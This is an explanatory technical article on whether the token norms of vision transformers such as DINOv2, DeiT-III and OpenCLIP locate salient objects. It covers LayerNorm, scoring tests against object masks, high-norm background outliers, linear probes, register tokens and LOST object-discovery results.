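# Does the L2 norm of vision-transformer patch tokens show where the salient objects are?

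## What the norm of a patch token is, and how to test it against objects

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Image classifiers, image-text models and many chatbots that accept pictures use ViTs. Each vector has a direction and a length. The length, or L2 norm, is a single number, so colouring each patch by its norm produces a heatmap of the image.

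This heatmap is a doubtful guide to the important objects in an image, since in many large vision transformers the longest vectors belong to patches of plain background. People sometimes read it as a map of those objects, and a similar reading had decent support for convolutional networks, the older architecture for images. How closely the heatmap relates to objects depends on what the vector length does inside the network and, more than one might expect, on how one scores the heatmap against an object.

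### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches 16 pixels wide, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector with $D$ entries, where $D$ is 768, 1,024 or 1,280 in the paper's three model sizes. The network adds a learned position embedding to each vector to encode the patch's position in the image. It also puts one more learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any patch, and the remaining vectors are the patch tokens.

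The sequence then passes through 12, 24 or 32 layers, and each layer contains two blocks. In the attention block, tokens exchange information. The block computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after a softmax, gives the weight with which the second token's value flows into the first. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned weights. The MLP block is a small two-layer network that processes each token on its own. Neither block overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was there before:

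$$\mathbf z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf z_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf z_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf z'_\ell)) + \mathbf z'_\ell$$

Here $\mathbf z_\ell$ stands for all tokens after layer $\ell$, MSA for the multi-head attention block and LN for LayerNorm. A patch token after layer 8 is therefore the sum of the original patch embedding and sixteen block outputs, and its norm is the length of that sum. The norm can grow gradually, because many outputs point the same way, or suddenly, because a single block adds a very large vector to the token.

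LayerNorm sits in front of every block. For a token $x$ with $D$ entries,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1D\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1D\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ come from the entries of that one token. All patches share the learned scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, as *Dual PatchNorm* (Kumar, Dehghani and Houlsby, 2023) explains for vision transformers. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

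The token norm is $\|x\|=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's $D$ entries, then $\|x\|^2 = D(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. LayerNorm subtracts $\mu$ and divides by $\sigma$, so it removes both quantities that determine the norm. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* that, without the learned scales and shifts, every token has a norm of exactly $\sqrt D$ after LayerNorm, which is 27.7 for $D = 768$.

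With the scales and shifts included again, the output lengths vary a little. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes the set of possible outputs as part of an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched along some axes. But a token's direction determines where it lands on the ellipsoid, so multiplying the token by ten leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the operation, lists this invariance.

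### The norm map, the attention map and the choice of layer

The norm map is the grid of values $n_j = \|x_j\|$, one for each patch $j$. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, call it a feature map, which can be slightly misleading because in work on convolutional networks a feature map is the output of a single channel. They compute it from the tokens of the final layer, before the model's last LayerNorm. This order is essential because LayerNorm first rescales every token to length $\sqrt D$ and then applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so norms taken afterwards would differ only through $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the direction of each token. Code that returns a model's final output may well return the tokens after this LayerNorm, in which case the map has to be computed from the vectors one step earlier.

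The attention map is a different object, although the two often appear side by side. It shows the weights with which the CLS token attends to each patch. In a single head these are

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q_{\mathrm{CLS}}\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_{\mathrm{CLS}}\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key and $d_h$ is their number of entries; the sum runs over all tokens, the CLS token included. Baxevanakis and colleagues average the weights over the heads of the final layer. A spike in one map need not appear in the other: in the large version of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, they found images with a dominant spike in the attention map and a much cleaner norm map.

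Both maps can be computed at every layer, and the choice of layer changes what they show. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) tracked the largest patch norm after each attention and MLP block over 1,000 ImageNet images and found that extreme values first appear at layer 6, so a norm map from layer 3 of that network would not show them.

The last layer has problems of its own. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that patch tokens keep their spatial information through the network until the last attention block, which mixes them much as average pooling would. Their test was simple. They took the classification head of a base-sized model, which had only ever received the CLS token, and applied it to single patch tokens of the final layer without any retraining. It classified 75.75% of the ImageNet validation images correctly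 on average over the patches, against 84.20% for the CLS token. If a patch of sky at the edge of the picture yields the class of the dog in the middle, the content of a final-layer token says rather little about its own patch. (Its length might still differ from that of its neighbours; the experiment did not address that.)

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out in *The Explainability Illusion* that the head of most classifiers takes only the CLS token, so the training loss does not depend on the last layer's patch tokens or directly penalise odd values in them. For such models they use the second-to-last layer. They use the last layer for DINOv2, whose official classification head also takes the mean of the final patch tokens. A norm map is therefore hard to interpret unless its layer is stated.

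### Why the norm might mark objects

The expectation comes from convolutional networks. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, wanted to train a small network to concentrate on the same places as a larger one, and for that they needed a map of where a network concentrates. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of $C$ channels, each a grid of activations. They collapsed the stack $A$ into one grid by summing powers of absolute values over the channels:

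$$F^p_{\mathrm{sum}}(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|A_i|^p$$

At $p=2$, each position gets the squared L2 norm of its activation vector, so the result is the square of the norm map. They explicitly assumed that the absolute value of an activation indicates how important that neuron is for the given input. From visualisations of several networks, they reported that the maps correlate with the position of the predicted object, and more so in networks with higher accuracy. Here too, the response depended on depth: early layers responded to low-level gradients, middle layers to distinctive parts such as eyes or wheels, and top layers to whole objects.

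On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, one student network had an error of 8.77% when trained alone and 7.93% when it also learned to match the $p=2$ maps of a wider teacher. This gain is good evidence that the maps contain information useful for classification, but weaker evidence that they show where objects are, since a map can help a student without outlining any object.

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, tested a similar measure against objects. They took VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and summed its 512 final channels at each position of a 7 by 7 grid. Because these activations are never negative, the sum is the L1 norm of the vector, which is closely related to the L2 norm. They reasoned that a single channel may fire on a bird's tail in one photograph and a patch of grass in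 another, but that a place where many channels fire together is probably an object. The method keeps every position whose sum exceeds the mean of the grid, then keeps only the largest connected region and draws a box around it.

| Test images | Boxes correct | Without the largest-region step |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.79% | 45.18% |
| Dogs | 78.86% | 68.67% |
| Aircraft | 94.91% | 59.83% |
| Cars | 90.96% | 79.36% |

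A box counts as correct when its overlap with the true box, divided by the area of their union, exceeds one half. The aircraft figure is impressive because most aircraft boxes cover less than half of the picture, so a box around the whole image would usually fail. But for birds and aircraft, more than 30 points of the result come from a clean-up step that relies on noise coming in smaller pieces than the object. The photographs also make the task easier because they fit the method's assumption, noted in *Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization* (2017), that each image has one main object and none from other categories.

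There is a good reason why length should carry evidence in such networks. Many convolutional classifiers average the final activation vectors $a_j$ over all $N$ positions and apply a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ for class $c$. Apart from a constant, the score for the class is then

$$\frac1N\sum_j w_c\cdot a_j=\frac1N\sum_j \|w_c\|\,\|a_j\|\cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $w_c$ and $a_j$. The length $\|a_j\|$ is a factor in what position $j$ contributes. A vector of length zero adds nothing, and doubling a vector doubles its effect. Researchers still draw norm maps with this kind of comparison in mind: *Norm or Direction?* (2026) takes a high token norm as a sign of large activation at that place, and sets the norm map beside Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to find the regions that contribute most to a classification.

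### Why it might not

In a vision transformer that factor is missing. A patch influences the CLS token through attention, and both the weight it receives and the value it passes on come from the patch token after LayerNorm. A token with norm 300 and a token with norm 30 in the same direction have the same key and the same value, so they contribute equally. Brody and colleagues argue that this equal footing is useful to attention. If keys may differ in length, a key that lies in the interior of the region spanned by the others can never get the highest score, whatever the query. In a tiny language model trained without the rescaling, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer were in that position, and with the rescaling none were. (The model had only 8 entries per vector, and they expect the problem to fade in wide models. The geometry of LayerNorm itself holds at any width.)

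Length still has one direct effect, which is that a longer token is harder to change. Each block computes its output from the rescaled token, but the network adds that output to the token at its original length. If the MLP block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the token, a token of norm 30 turns by about 18 degrees and a token of norm 300 by about 2. A token that is hard to change could belong to an important object, or equally to a patch the network uses for something else.

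In practice, LayerNorm does not remove all information about a token's length, because the few entries that made the token long can dominate its direction after rescaling. *Bifocal* (2026) gives this explanation for an effect of the norm on attention.

Another reason for doubt is that the norm combines all entries of a token, whatever each one responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues plotted single features of a vision transformer (entries of the wide hidden layer inside the MLP block) patch by patch, and the plots behaved like saliency maps. In their example, a layer-5 feature was active on nearly every patch of a gravel road but not on the lizard sitting on it. Individual features can thus be well localised and mark the background, and there is no general reason for the norm to be higher on the lizard. The architecture therefore doesn't determine whether the norm shows where the salient objects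 are, and only a comparison with real objects can settle this for a given model.

### Three tests against an object mask

The comparison requires a mask (the set of pixels that belong to the salient object) and a rule for patches on its edge. Schaffer and colleagues count a patch as object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the mask and as background otherwise. We write $O$ for the object patches and $B$ for the background patches.

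The *top-patch test* checks whether the patch with the highest norm lies in $O$. A random patch would pass with a probability equal to the object's share of the image area.

The *AUC* (area under the curve, a standard measure of ranking) is the probability that a randomly chosen object patch has a higher norm than a randomly chosen background patch, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|O|\,|B|}\sum_{i\in O}\sum_{j\in B}\Big(\mathbf 1[n_i>n_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[n_i=n_j]\Big)$$

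A value of 1 means every object patch has a larger norm than every background patch, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means background patches tend to have larger norms.

The *norm share* is the sum of the norms in $O$ divided by the sum over all patches. It must be compared with the object's share of the area, which is the norm share a uniform map would give.

Here is an invented norm map of 16 patches, with the object in the middle four:

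$$\begin{pmatrix}30&30&30&300\\30&\mathbf{50}&\mathbf{50}&30\\30&\mathbf{50}&\mathbf{50}&30\\30&30&30&30\end{pmatrix}$$

The four object patches each have norm 50, eleven background patches each have norm 30, and the twelfth background patch, a high-norm outlier, has norm 300. The outlier has the highest norm, so the top-patch test fails. Each object patch has a higher norm than 11 of the 12 background patches, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92, which is close to perfect. The object patches account for 200 of the total norm of 830, or 24%, and cover 25% of the area. By that measure, the map is slightly worse than one with the same norm everywhere.

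Then there is the heatmap as a person would see it. Plotting software commonly applies min-max scaling, which sends the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The object patches end up at (50 − 30)/(300 − 30) = 0.07, nearly the colour of the background, next to one glaring dot in the corner. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe the same nuisance in real maps, where the remaining patches get values too low to make out. Replacing the 300 by a 30 shows how much of this is due to a single patch:

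| | Chance level | With the outlier | Outlier replaced by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top patch on the object | 25% | no | yes |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Norm share of the object | 25% | 24% | 36% |
| Object after min-max scaling | none | 0.07 | 1.00 |

All three tests describe the map correctly. The AUC depends only on the order of the patches, so one misplaced patch lowers it only slightly, however extreme its value. For the same reason, the AUC would still be 0.92 if the object norms were 31 instead of 50, even though the difference between object and background would then be too small to see and might be noise.

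The norm share depends on the magnitudes of the norms. It exceeds the area share exactly when the mean norm on the object exceeds the mean norm on the background. Schaffer and colleagues make this kind of comparison for their own patch scores. In the example, the mean is 50 on the object and 52.5 on the background, and the background mean is higher only because of the outlier. The rule of Wei and colleagues would fail here for a similar reason. All four object patches fall below the grid mean of 51.9, and the method would draw its box around the outlier.

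*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that 2.37% of DINOv2 tokens have a norm above 150, while most have norms between 0 and 100. Suppose that in some image all of these high-norm tokens lie on the background, the object covers a quarter of the area, and the ranking is otherwise perfect. The AUC would be about 0.97, but the top-patch test would fail. A study that reported only one of these results could therefore support either conclusion about the same model, depending on which one it reported.

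It is best to compute each score within an image and then average over images, because overall norm levels may differ between images. It also helps to compare the norms with a fixed map that is bright in the middle. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so such a map would beat chance on all three tests.

### The linear probe

Tests against a mask show where the high-norm tokens lie. To find out what a token contains, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect tokens $x$ from many images, train a linear model $Wx+b$ to predict some property from a single token, and test it on new images. They use a linear model because it has little capacity to compute the property itself, so a high score should mean that the information was already in the token in an accessible form.

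Baxevanakis and colleagues, who repeat and extend earlier experiments, use three such probes. They score ordinary patch tokens separately from outliers, which they define as the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model. One probe predicts the patch's position on the grid, which a random guess among 196 patches gets right about 0.5% of the time. Another reconstructs the patch's colour values. Both test for local information, which a token should have if it still represents its own piece of the image. The third predicts the ImageNet class of the whole picture from one token, which may be the CLS token, a random ordinary patch token or a random outlier. If a patch token does well on this probe and badly on the other two, it no longer describes its patch, and its norm is unlikely to reflect what the patch shows.

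Ghiasi and colleagues applied an existing classification head to patch tokens without training anything for the purpose, so a failure could mean only that patch tokens store the class in a different format from the CLS token. A trained probe can adapt to that format, but its success doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Testing that requires changing the tokens and observing the effect on the output.

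## DINOv2: the largest norms lie on plain background

Researchers noticed the large-norm background tokens because DINOv2 (2023) did badly at a task that its weaker predecessor, DINO (2021), handled well. Both models learn without labels. In DINO, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on differently cropped and altered versions of the same image. DINOv2 kept this scheme, added a second objective in which the network predicts masked patches, and trained on a curated set of 142 million images. Its frozen tokens gave strong results in segmentation and depth estimation, even with only a linear model on top.

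*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Timothée Darcet and three colleagues, began with an exception to this success. When used with LOST, a method that finds objects without using labels, DINOv2 did no better than networks trained on class labels and much worse than DINO.

### How LOST finds an object

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, designed LOST to draw a box around one object in an image, using only the patches of that image. It represents each patch $p$ by its key $k_p$ from the last attention layer, with the keys of all heads joined into one vector. The method rests on two assumptions. Patches of the same object should have keys that correlate positively with one another and negatively with those of the background, and the object should cover less area than the background. An object patch then has fewer positive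 partners than a background patch, so LOST counts them:

$$d_p=\sum_q \mathbf 1[k_p\cdot k_q\ge 0]$$

The patch with the lowest count becomes the seed. LOST takes the 100 patches with the lowest counts and keeps those whose keys correlate positively with the seed's key. It then marks any patch in the image as object if the patch's dot products with this group add up to zero or more. Finally, it draws the box around the connected region that contains the seed.

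The score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images with a correct box, by the same overlap rule that Wei and colleagues used. On VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with labelled boxes, LOST reached 61.9% with a small DINO model and 60.1% with a base-sized one. A box drawn from DINO's attention map, using the attention head that worked best across the whole dataset, reached 45.8%. LOST reached 16.9% with a vision transformer trained on class labels, but Siméoni and colleagues could not tell whether DINO's objective or its heavier image alterations caused the gap.

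LOST doesn't use the norm map. The sign of $k_p\cdot k_q$ doesn't depend on the length of either key, and the keys are computed from tokens after LayerNorm. A failure of LOST therefore points to a problem with the direction of some keys. For instance, a background patch whose key differed from those of its neighbours would have few positive partners and could become the seed, so the box would start from the wrong place. The connection between these failures and token norm was a separate observation.

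### A few tokens ten times as long as the rest

Darcet and colleagues mapped the final-layer patch norms of a base-sized DINO and of the largest DINOv2, the 40-layer ViT-g. DINO's map had no extreme values, but in DINOv2's map a few patches had roughly ten times the norm of the others, and these were the patches that looked like artefacts.

Over a small set of images, most DINOv2 tokens had norms in one large group, and a small group had norms far above it. This made it easy to choose a cutoff by eye. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" sets it at 150 but notes that other models may need a different value. 2.37% of tokens exceed the cutoff, which is about six patches per image on a 16 by 16 grid.

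Three further measurements narrowed down when the outliers arise:

- **Depth.** They separate from the other tokens at about layer 15 of the 40.
- **Training time.** They appear only after a third of the training, so the architecture alone does not produce them.
- **Model size.** Of six sizes of DINOv2, from tiny to giant, only the three largest have them.

The last result complicates the comparison with DINO. Base-sized DINOv2 has no outliers either, so a base-sized DINO without them doesn't show that DINO's training method prevents them. A giant DINO might have had them too. Size is also not a general explanation, because the attention maps of two other models, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, already had artefacts at base size. Darcet and colleagues say that they could not fully determine which aspects of training are responsible. (Within DINOv2, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*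 later located the jump in norm after MLP blocks, where fewer than 25 neurons respond strongly to the outlier patches.)

### Patches that resemble their neighbours

To find out what kind of patch becomes an outlier, Darcet and colleagues went back to the start of the network. They took the vector $e_j$ of each patch immediately after the patch embedding layer, before any attention block had mixed the patches, and computed its cosine similarity with the four adjacent patches:

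$$\cos(e_j,e_k)=\frac{e_j\cdot e_k}{\|e_j\|\,\|e_k\|}$$

They then split the patches by whether the norm of their final token exceeded 150. The patches that would later exceed it were very similar to their neighbours. A typical example is a patch of clear sky surrounded by more clear sky. Such a patch is redundant because the adjacent patches hold nearly the same information, so the network could drop its content and lose little.

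This test measures redundancy, which isn't quite the same as background, since a patch in the middle of a black horse would also pass. The claim that outliers lie on the background rests on the published maps, where they often appear in uniform background areas, and on a count by grid position, which showed that they are more common near the border of the image than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues say this is because subjects are usually centred, which leaves mostly background at the border.

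These results don't include the share of outliers that fall inside an object mask, and the study did not calculate any of the scores that compare a norm map with a mask. But all the evidence suggests that the highest norms tend to be near the border and on uniform patches, so a norm map should do badly on the top-patch test, probably worse than picking a patch at random.

The same count revealed a defect unrelated to image content. In the official DINOv2 models, the outliers formed vertical stripes across the grid, and at some positions more than 20% of the tokens were outliers. The training code seems to be the cause. DINOv2 learns a 16 by 16 grid of position embeddings but also trains on small crops with a 7 by 7 grid, and the code shrank the larger grid to the smaller one without antialiasing, the smoothing this step should include. Gradients passed back through this operation form a similar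 striped pattern. When Darcet and colleagues trained their own models with antialiasing, the stripes vanished but the preference for the border remained. A patch's norm in the official models therefore partly reflects which column the patch is in.

### What a linear probe can read from the outliers

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes on DINOv2's tokens to test whether outliers still describe their patches, as they would if they were ordinary tokens multiplied by a large number. The researchers began with two kinds of local information.

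| Probe | Ordinary tokens | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position on the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |

The outliers do worse on all three measures. Their pixel reconstruction error is larger even though they come mostly from uniform patches, which should be the easiest to reconstruct because their average colour describes them almost completely.

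The outliers still retain some information about their position. On a 16 by 16 grid, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time, and the probe is right for more than a fifth of the outliers. Part of this accuracy may come from the outliers' uneven distribution, since a probe that detects an outlier can predict a position where outliers are common. The average distance between predicted and true positions also suggests this, because the probe's errors tend to be small for ordinary tokens and large for outliers.

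The class probe tests for global information, meaning information about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues ran it on 14 datasets, with one token of each kind picked at random. Seven of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | CLS token | Ordinary token | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4% | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
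| Flowers | 99.7% | 59.5% | 99.6% |
| Birds | 91.3% | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| Aircraft | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Cars | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The Aircraft result is the most informative of these. Given a single outlier token, a linear model classifies the aircraft type correctly in 79.1% of the images, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token, which may well lie on the aircraft itself. If the outlier is a patch of sky, its pixels contain nothing that distinguishes one type of aircraft from another, so the information must have come from other patches through attention.

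On ImageNet the difference is only 3.2 points, so ordinary tokens evidently hold a lot of global information too. The difference is probably not an accident of which tokens were picked, because repeating the random choice gave a standard deviation of 0.7 points for the outlier score and 0.1 for the ordinary score. Ordinary tokens may score high on ImageNet because its classes are coarse enough for many patch tokens to contain the class in some form, while aircraft types differ in details that only a few tokens gather. This would not explain why the outliers fall 17 points short of the CLS token on ImageNet but almost equal it on flowers, and the paper offers no explanation. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet probe on the same model and found a considerably wider gap between outliers and ordinary tokens.

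### The hypothesis, and what the probes leave open

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant tokens and use them "to store, process and retrieve global information". A patch of sky, for example, holds little unique information, so the network overwrites it with information about the whole image, which later layers can read through attention. On this account the behaviour is useful to the model, and the only harm is that it happens in patch tokens, which lose their local content.

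The evidence supports some parts of this hypothesis better than others. There is good evidence, at least for DINOv2, that outliers contain global information. It is plausible that outliers form at certain patches because those patches are redundant, but the neighbour test shows only that outliers and redundancy occur together, and the stripes show that position has an independent effect. The probes don't support the claims about processing and retrieval, because the scores would be the same if the outliers held an unused copy of the CLS token's contents.

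The hypothesis also doesn't explain why these tokens have large norms. A network could store global information in a token of ordinary norm, and the CLS token shows that a single vector can hold information about the whole image. A token with a large norm is harder to change, so it might store information more reliably, but the experiments don't test this. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the main findings for ViT-g but still describe the source of the large norms as an open question.

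A result from masked autoencoders fits the hypothesis. These models are trained only to reconstruct hidden patches, which is a local task, and Darcet and colleagues saw no artefacts in the output of a large one. They suggest that a network without a global objective does not need to gather global information in its patches. However, this is a single model, and it differs from DINOv2 in more than the objective, since its frozen features are fairly weak (75% on ImageNet with a linear probe).

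### Giving the model somewhere else to put it

To give the network spare tokens, Darcet and colleagues added several tokens, called registers, to the input after the patch embedding layer. Each register starts, like the CLS token, from a learned vector that is the same for every image. Registers take part in attention in every layer, so attention can move information between registers and patches. The model discards the registers at the end, and the training loss still uses only the CLS token and the patch tokens. Burtsev and colleagues had added similar memory tokens to translation models in 2020.

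Registers of this kind have to be present during training, so the test required new models. The paper covers three training methods, each run with and without registers:

- DINOv2, at the large size, on the images of ImageNet-22k;
- DeiT-III, a method for training classifiers on labels, at base size on ImageNet-22k;
- OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, at base size on licensed pictures and text from Shutterstock.

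The two models in each pair differ only in the registers, so the comparisons are fair. However, these are not the models people usually download, and the DINOv2 here is smaller than the ViT-g measured earlier and was trained on different data.

The high-norm outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in all three cases. In DINOv2, where the paper tracks the individual tokens, the high norms moved to the registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's attention maps. The main experiments use four, which adds less than 2% to the computation. DINOv2's performance rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet and from 46.6 to 47.9 on a segmentation benchmark, while the ImageNet results of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP barely changed.

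Repeating the probes on the new DINOv2 models showed that the registers had taken over the role of the outlier tokens and left the other tokens largely unchanged. Without registers, accuracy on Aircraft was 73.3% from an outlier token and 15.5% from an ordinary one. With one register, there were no outliers left to test, and accuracy was 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from an ordinary token. The ordinary tokens also kept their local information. The position probe was right for 66.3% of them without registers and 65.8% with four, and the pixel error was 15.9 and 16.0, respectively.

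This is better evidence than the probes alone because it comes from changing the model. It shows that the outliers serve some function that an extra token can also serve, though what that function is remains less certain. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes vision transformers in which a handful of extremely large entries have nearly the same values for every image. In the register model it examined, these entries were in one particular register, and accuracy remained comparable with the register features held fixed. Fixed features cannot carry information about a particular image, so for this purpose the registers seem to act as a constant, learned bias that attention can use.

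Both findings can be true. A token may have a few very large entries that hardly vary, which give it a large norm, and many smaller ones from which a probe can predict the type of aircraft. Its norm would then contain almost no information about the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found no clear gain from giving a classifier the registers in addition to the CLS token and the average patch token, which is a reason to doubt that the global content matters much for classification.

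### Object discovery with the new models

After removing the outliers, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST again. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes without and with registers on VOC 2007 and two other datasets. The DINO scores come from Siméoni and colleagues.

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
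| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |
| DINO, no registers | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |

DINOv2 gains 20.1 points on VOC 2007, which closes most of its gap with DINO but leaves it 6.5 points behind. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to the training method, because DINO's 61.9 comes from a small model with 16-pixel patches, while the new DINOv2 is a large model with 14-pixel patches. Such settings affect LOST's results, and the same small DINO scored only 55.5 with 8-pixel patches.

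DeiT-III's score more than doubled but remained poor. Outliers were evidently one reason LOST fails on this classifier, and there must be others.

OpenCLIP got slightly worse on all three collections, although its outliers had also disappeared. (A caption in the paper says that registers help all the models in object discovery, but this is inconsistent with the paper's results and main text.) The explanation is that Darcet and colleagues gave LOST the keys for DINOv2 but the values for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. In OpenCLIP without registers, maps made from the keys or queries have bright spots in the background, but maps made from the values do not. The learned matrix that turns a token into its value apparently filters out whatever makes the outliers different, so LOST's input had no artefacts even without registers.

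OpenCLIP's norm map thus had strong outliers, but value vectors from the same layer located objects better than DeiT-III's did, even when DeiT-III had registers. Patch tokens can therefore contain usable information about where objects are even when their norm map is bad. The improvement in DINOv2 also doesn't show that its norm map became good, because LOST relies almost entirely on the directions of the keys. Their lengths affect it only slightly, through the sums over the seed group and through a constant that Darcet and colleagues added to all the dot products to adjust for differences between models.

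### The norm map once the outliers are gone

The appendix of *Vision Transformers Need Registers* shows norm maps for all three pairs of models on a range of images. Without registers, the outliers stand out and coincide with the patches that look like artefacts. With registers, the outliers are absent. The paper draws no further conclusion from the maps. It doesn't claim that the remaining norm is higher on objects or compare the maps with object masks.

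The paper supports its statements about smoother "feature maps" with images of the tokens' first principal component, which is each token's coordinate along the direction in which tokens vary most. That coordinate can separate an object from its background even if all tokens have the same norm, so the statements are not such a claim, though they are easy to mistake for one. The paper also shows cleaner attention maps, but attention is a different quantity from both the norm and the principal component.

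The study therefore establishes that registers make the norm map smoother, but not whether the smoother map follows the objects. Looking at the heatmap is a poor way to find out. Once the outliers are gone, min-max scaling stretches the small differences among the remaining patches over the whole range of colours, so some pattern will appear whether or not it has anything to do with the main subject. Baxevanakis and colleagues found recognisable image structure in the norm maps of the small DINOv2, which has no such outliers to begin with. But an object can be recognisable in a heatmap because its patches have lower norms than their surroundings.

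## The same measurements on other architectures

Nearly all the token-by-token evidence in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* comes from one model, the giant version of DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the measurements on that model, then extended them to four families of plain vision transformers (DINO, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP) and two families with a different layout (Swin and PVT). They used public models instead of training new ones. Only DINOv2 had public versions with registers, so they couldn't test how registers affect the other families.

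A letter after a model's name gives its size: S for small, M for medium, B for base, L for large, H for huge and G for giant.

### An attention spike does not imply a high norm

In DINOv2-G the attention map and the norm map look almost the same, because the patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token also have the largest token norms. Darcet and colleagues could therefore use "artefact" and "high-norm token" as synonyms. In DINOv2-L the two maps differ, and a patch can dominate the attention map without having an unusually large norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues call such a patch a high-attention token and reserve "outlier" for tokens that stand out in the norm map.

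An attention map is therefore not a safe way to diagnose a model's norms. But the attention spikes in DINOv2-L may still be related to high-norm tokens, because the two maps come from different points in the final layer. The attention map is computed from the previous layer's output, whereas the norm map shows the tokens after the final layer has added two more vectors to each of them.

This matters in DINOv2-L because its norms change in the last layer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that outliers appear at the MLP block of layer 17 and attention sinks emerge soon after, but that the maximum patch norm drops in the output of the last layer. Such a drop is possible because a block can shorten a token by adding a vector that points the other way. Outliers are then hard to tell from normal patches, so the study identifies them one layer earlier. A patch token could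 therefore have a very large norm when the CLS token attends to it and a much smaller one in the final norm map.

Baxevanakis and colleagues did not compare the attention map with the norms from one layer earlier, so their examples show that the two final-layer maps can disagree, but not that the attention spikes fall on tokens that never had a large norm. Their layer-by-layer norm maps of DINOv2-L get worse after the middle layers, improve for a few layers, and then fill with artefacts again. In some sample images, a very small number of outliers survived to the final layer, and these were enough to spoil the final map.

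They also plotted the norms of the queries, keys and values in the last layer. In DINOv2-S and DINOv2-L, some patches had unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values, and most of these patches did not stand out in the final norm map. A long key can attract a lot of attention even if the final token has an ordinary length. In OpenCLIP-B, the patches with short queries, keys and values were the same ones that ended up with high norms. DeiT-III-M also had patches with short queries, keys and values, but they did not stand out in the final map. They found no pattern that held for all four models.

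### Small models have outliers too

The original study found outliers in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, which suggested that size mattered. The norm maps of Baxevanakis and colleagues also show outliers in DeiT-III-S and OpenCLIP-B, and in PVT and Swin models with fewer than 90 million parameters. DINO and the two smaller DINOv2 models had none.

OpenCLIP-B even had much higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP-H. That comparison means little by itself, because nothing fixes the overall scale of the norms in a model, and two models can differ in scale without differing in outliers. The shape of each model's own distribution is more informative. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the researchers describe three shapes:

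- **OpenCLIP-B** has a large group of tokens with low norms and a separate small group with much higher ones. The small group appears as saturated spots in the norm map.
- **DeiT-III-S** has a single group, mostly between 200 and 900, with a long tail up to 1,400. Its norm map looks noisy, with long tokens scattered over the image.
- **DINOv2-B** has one narrow, symmetric group and a norm map with almost no artefacts.

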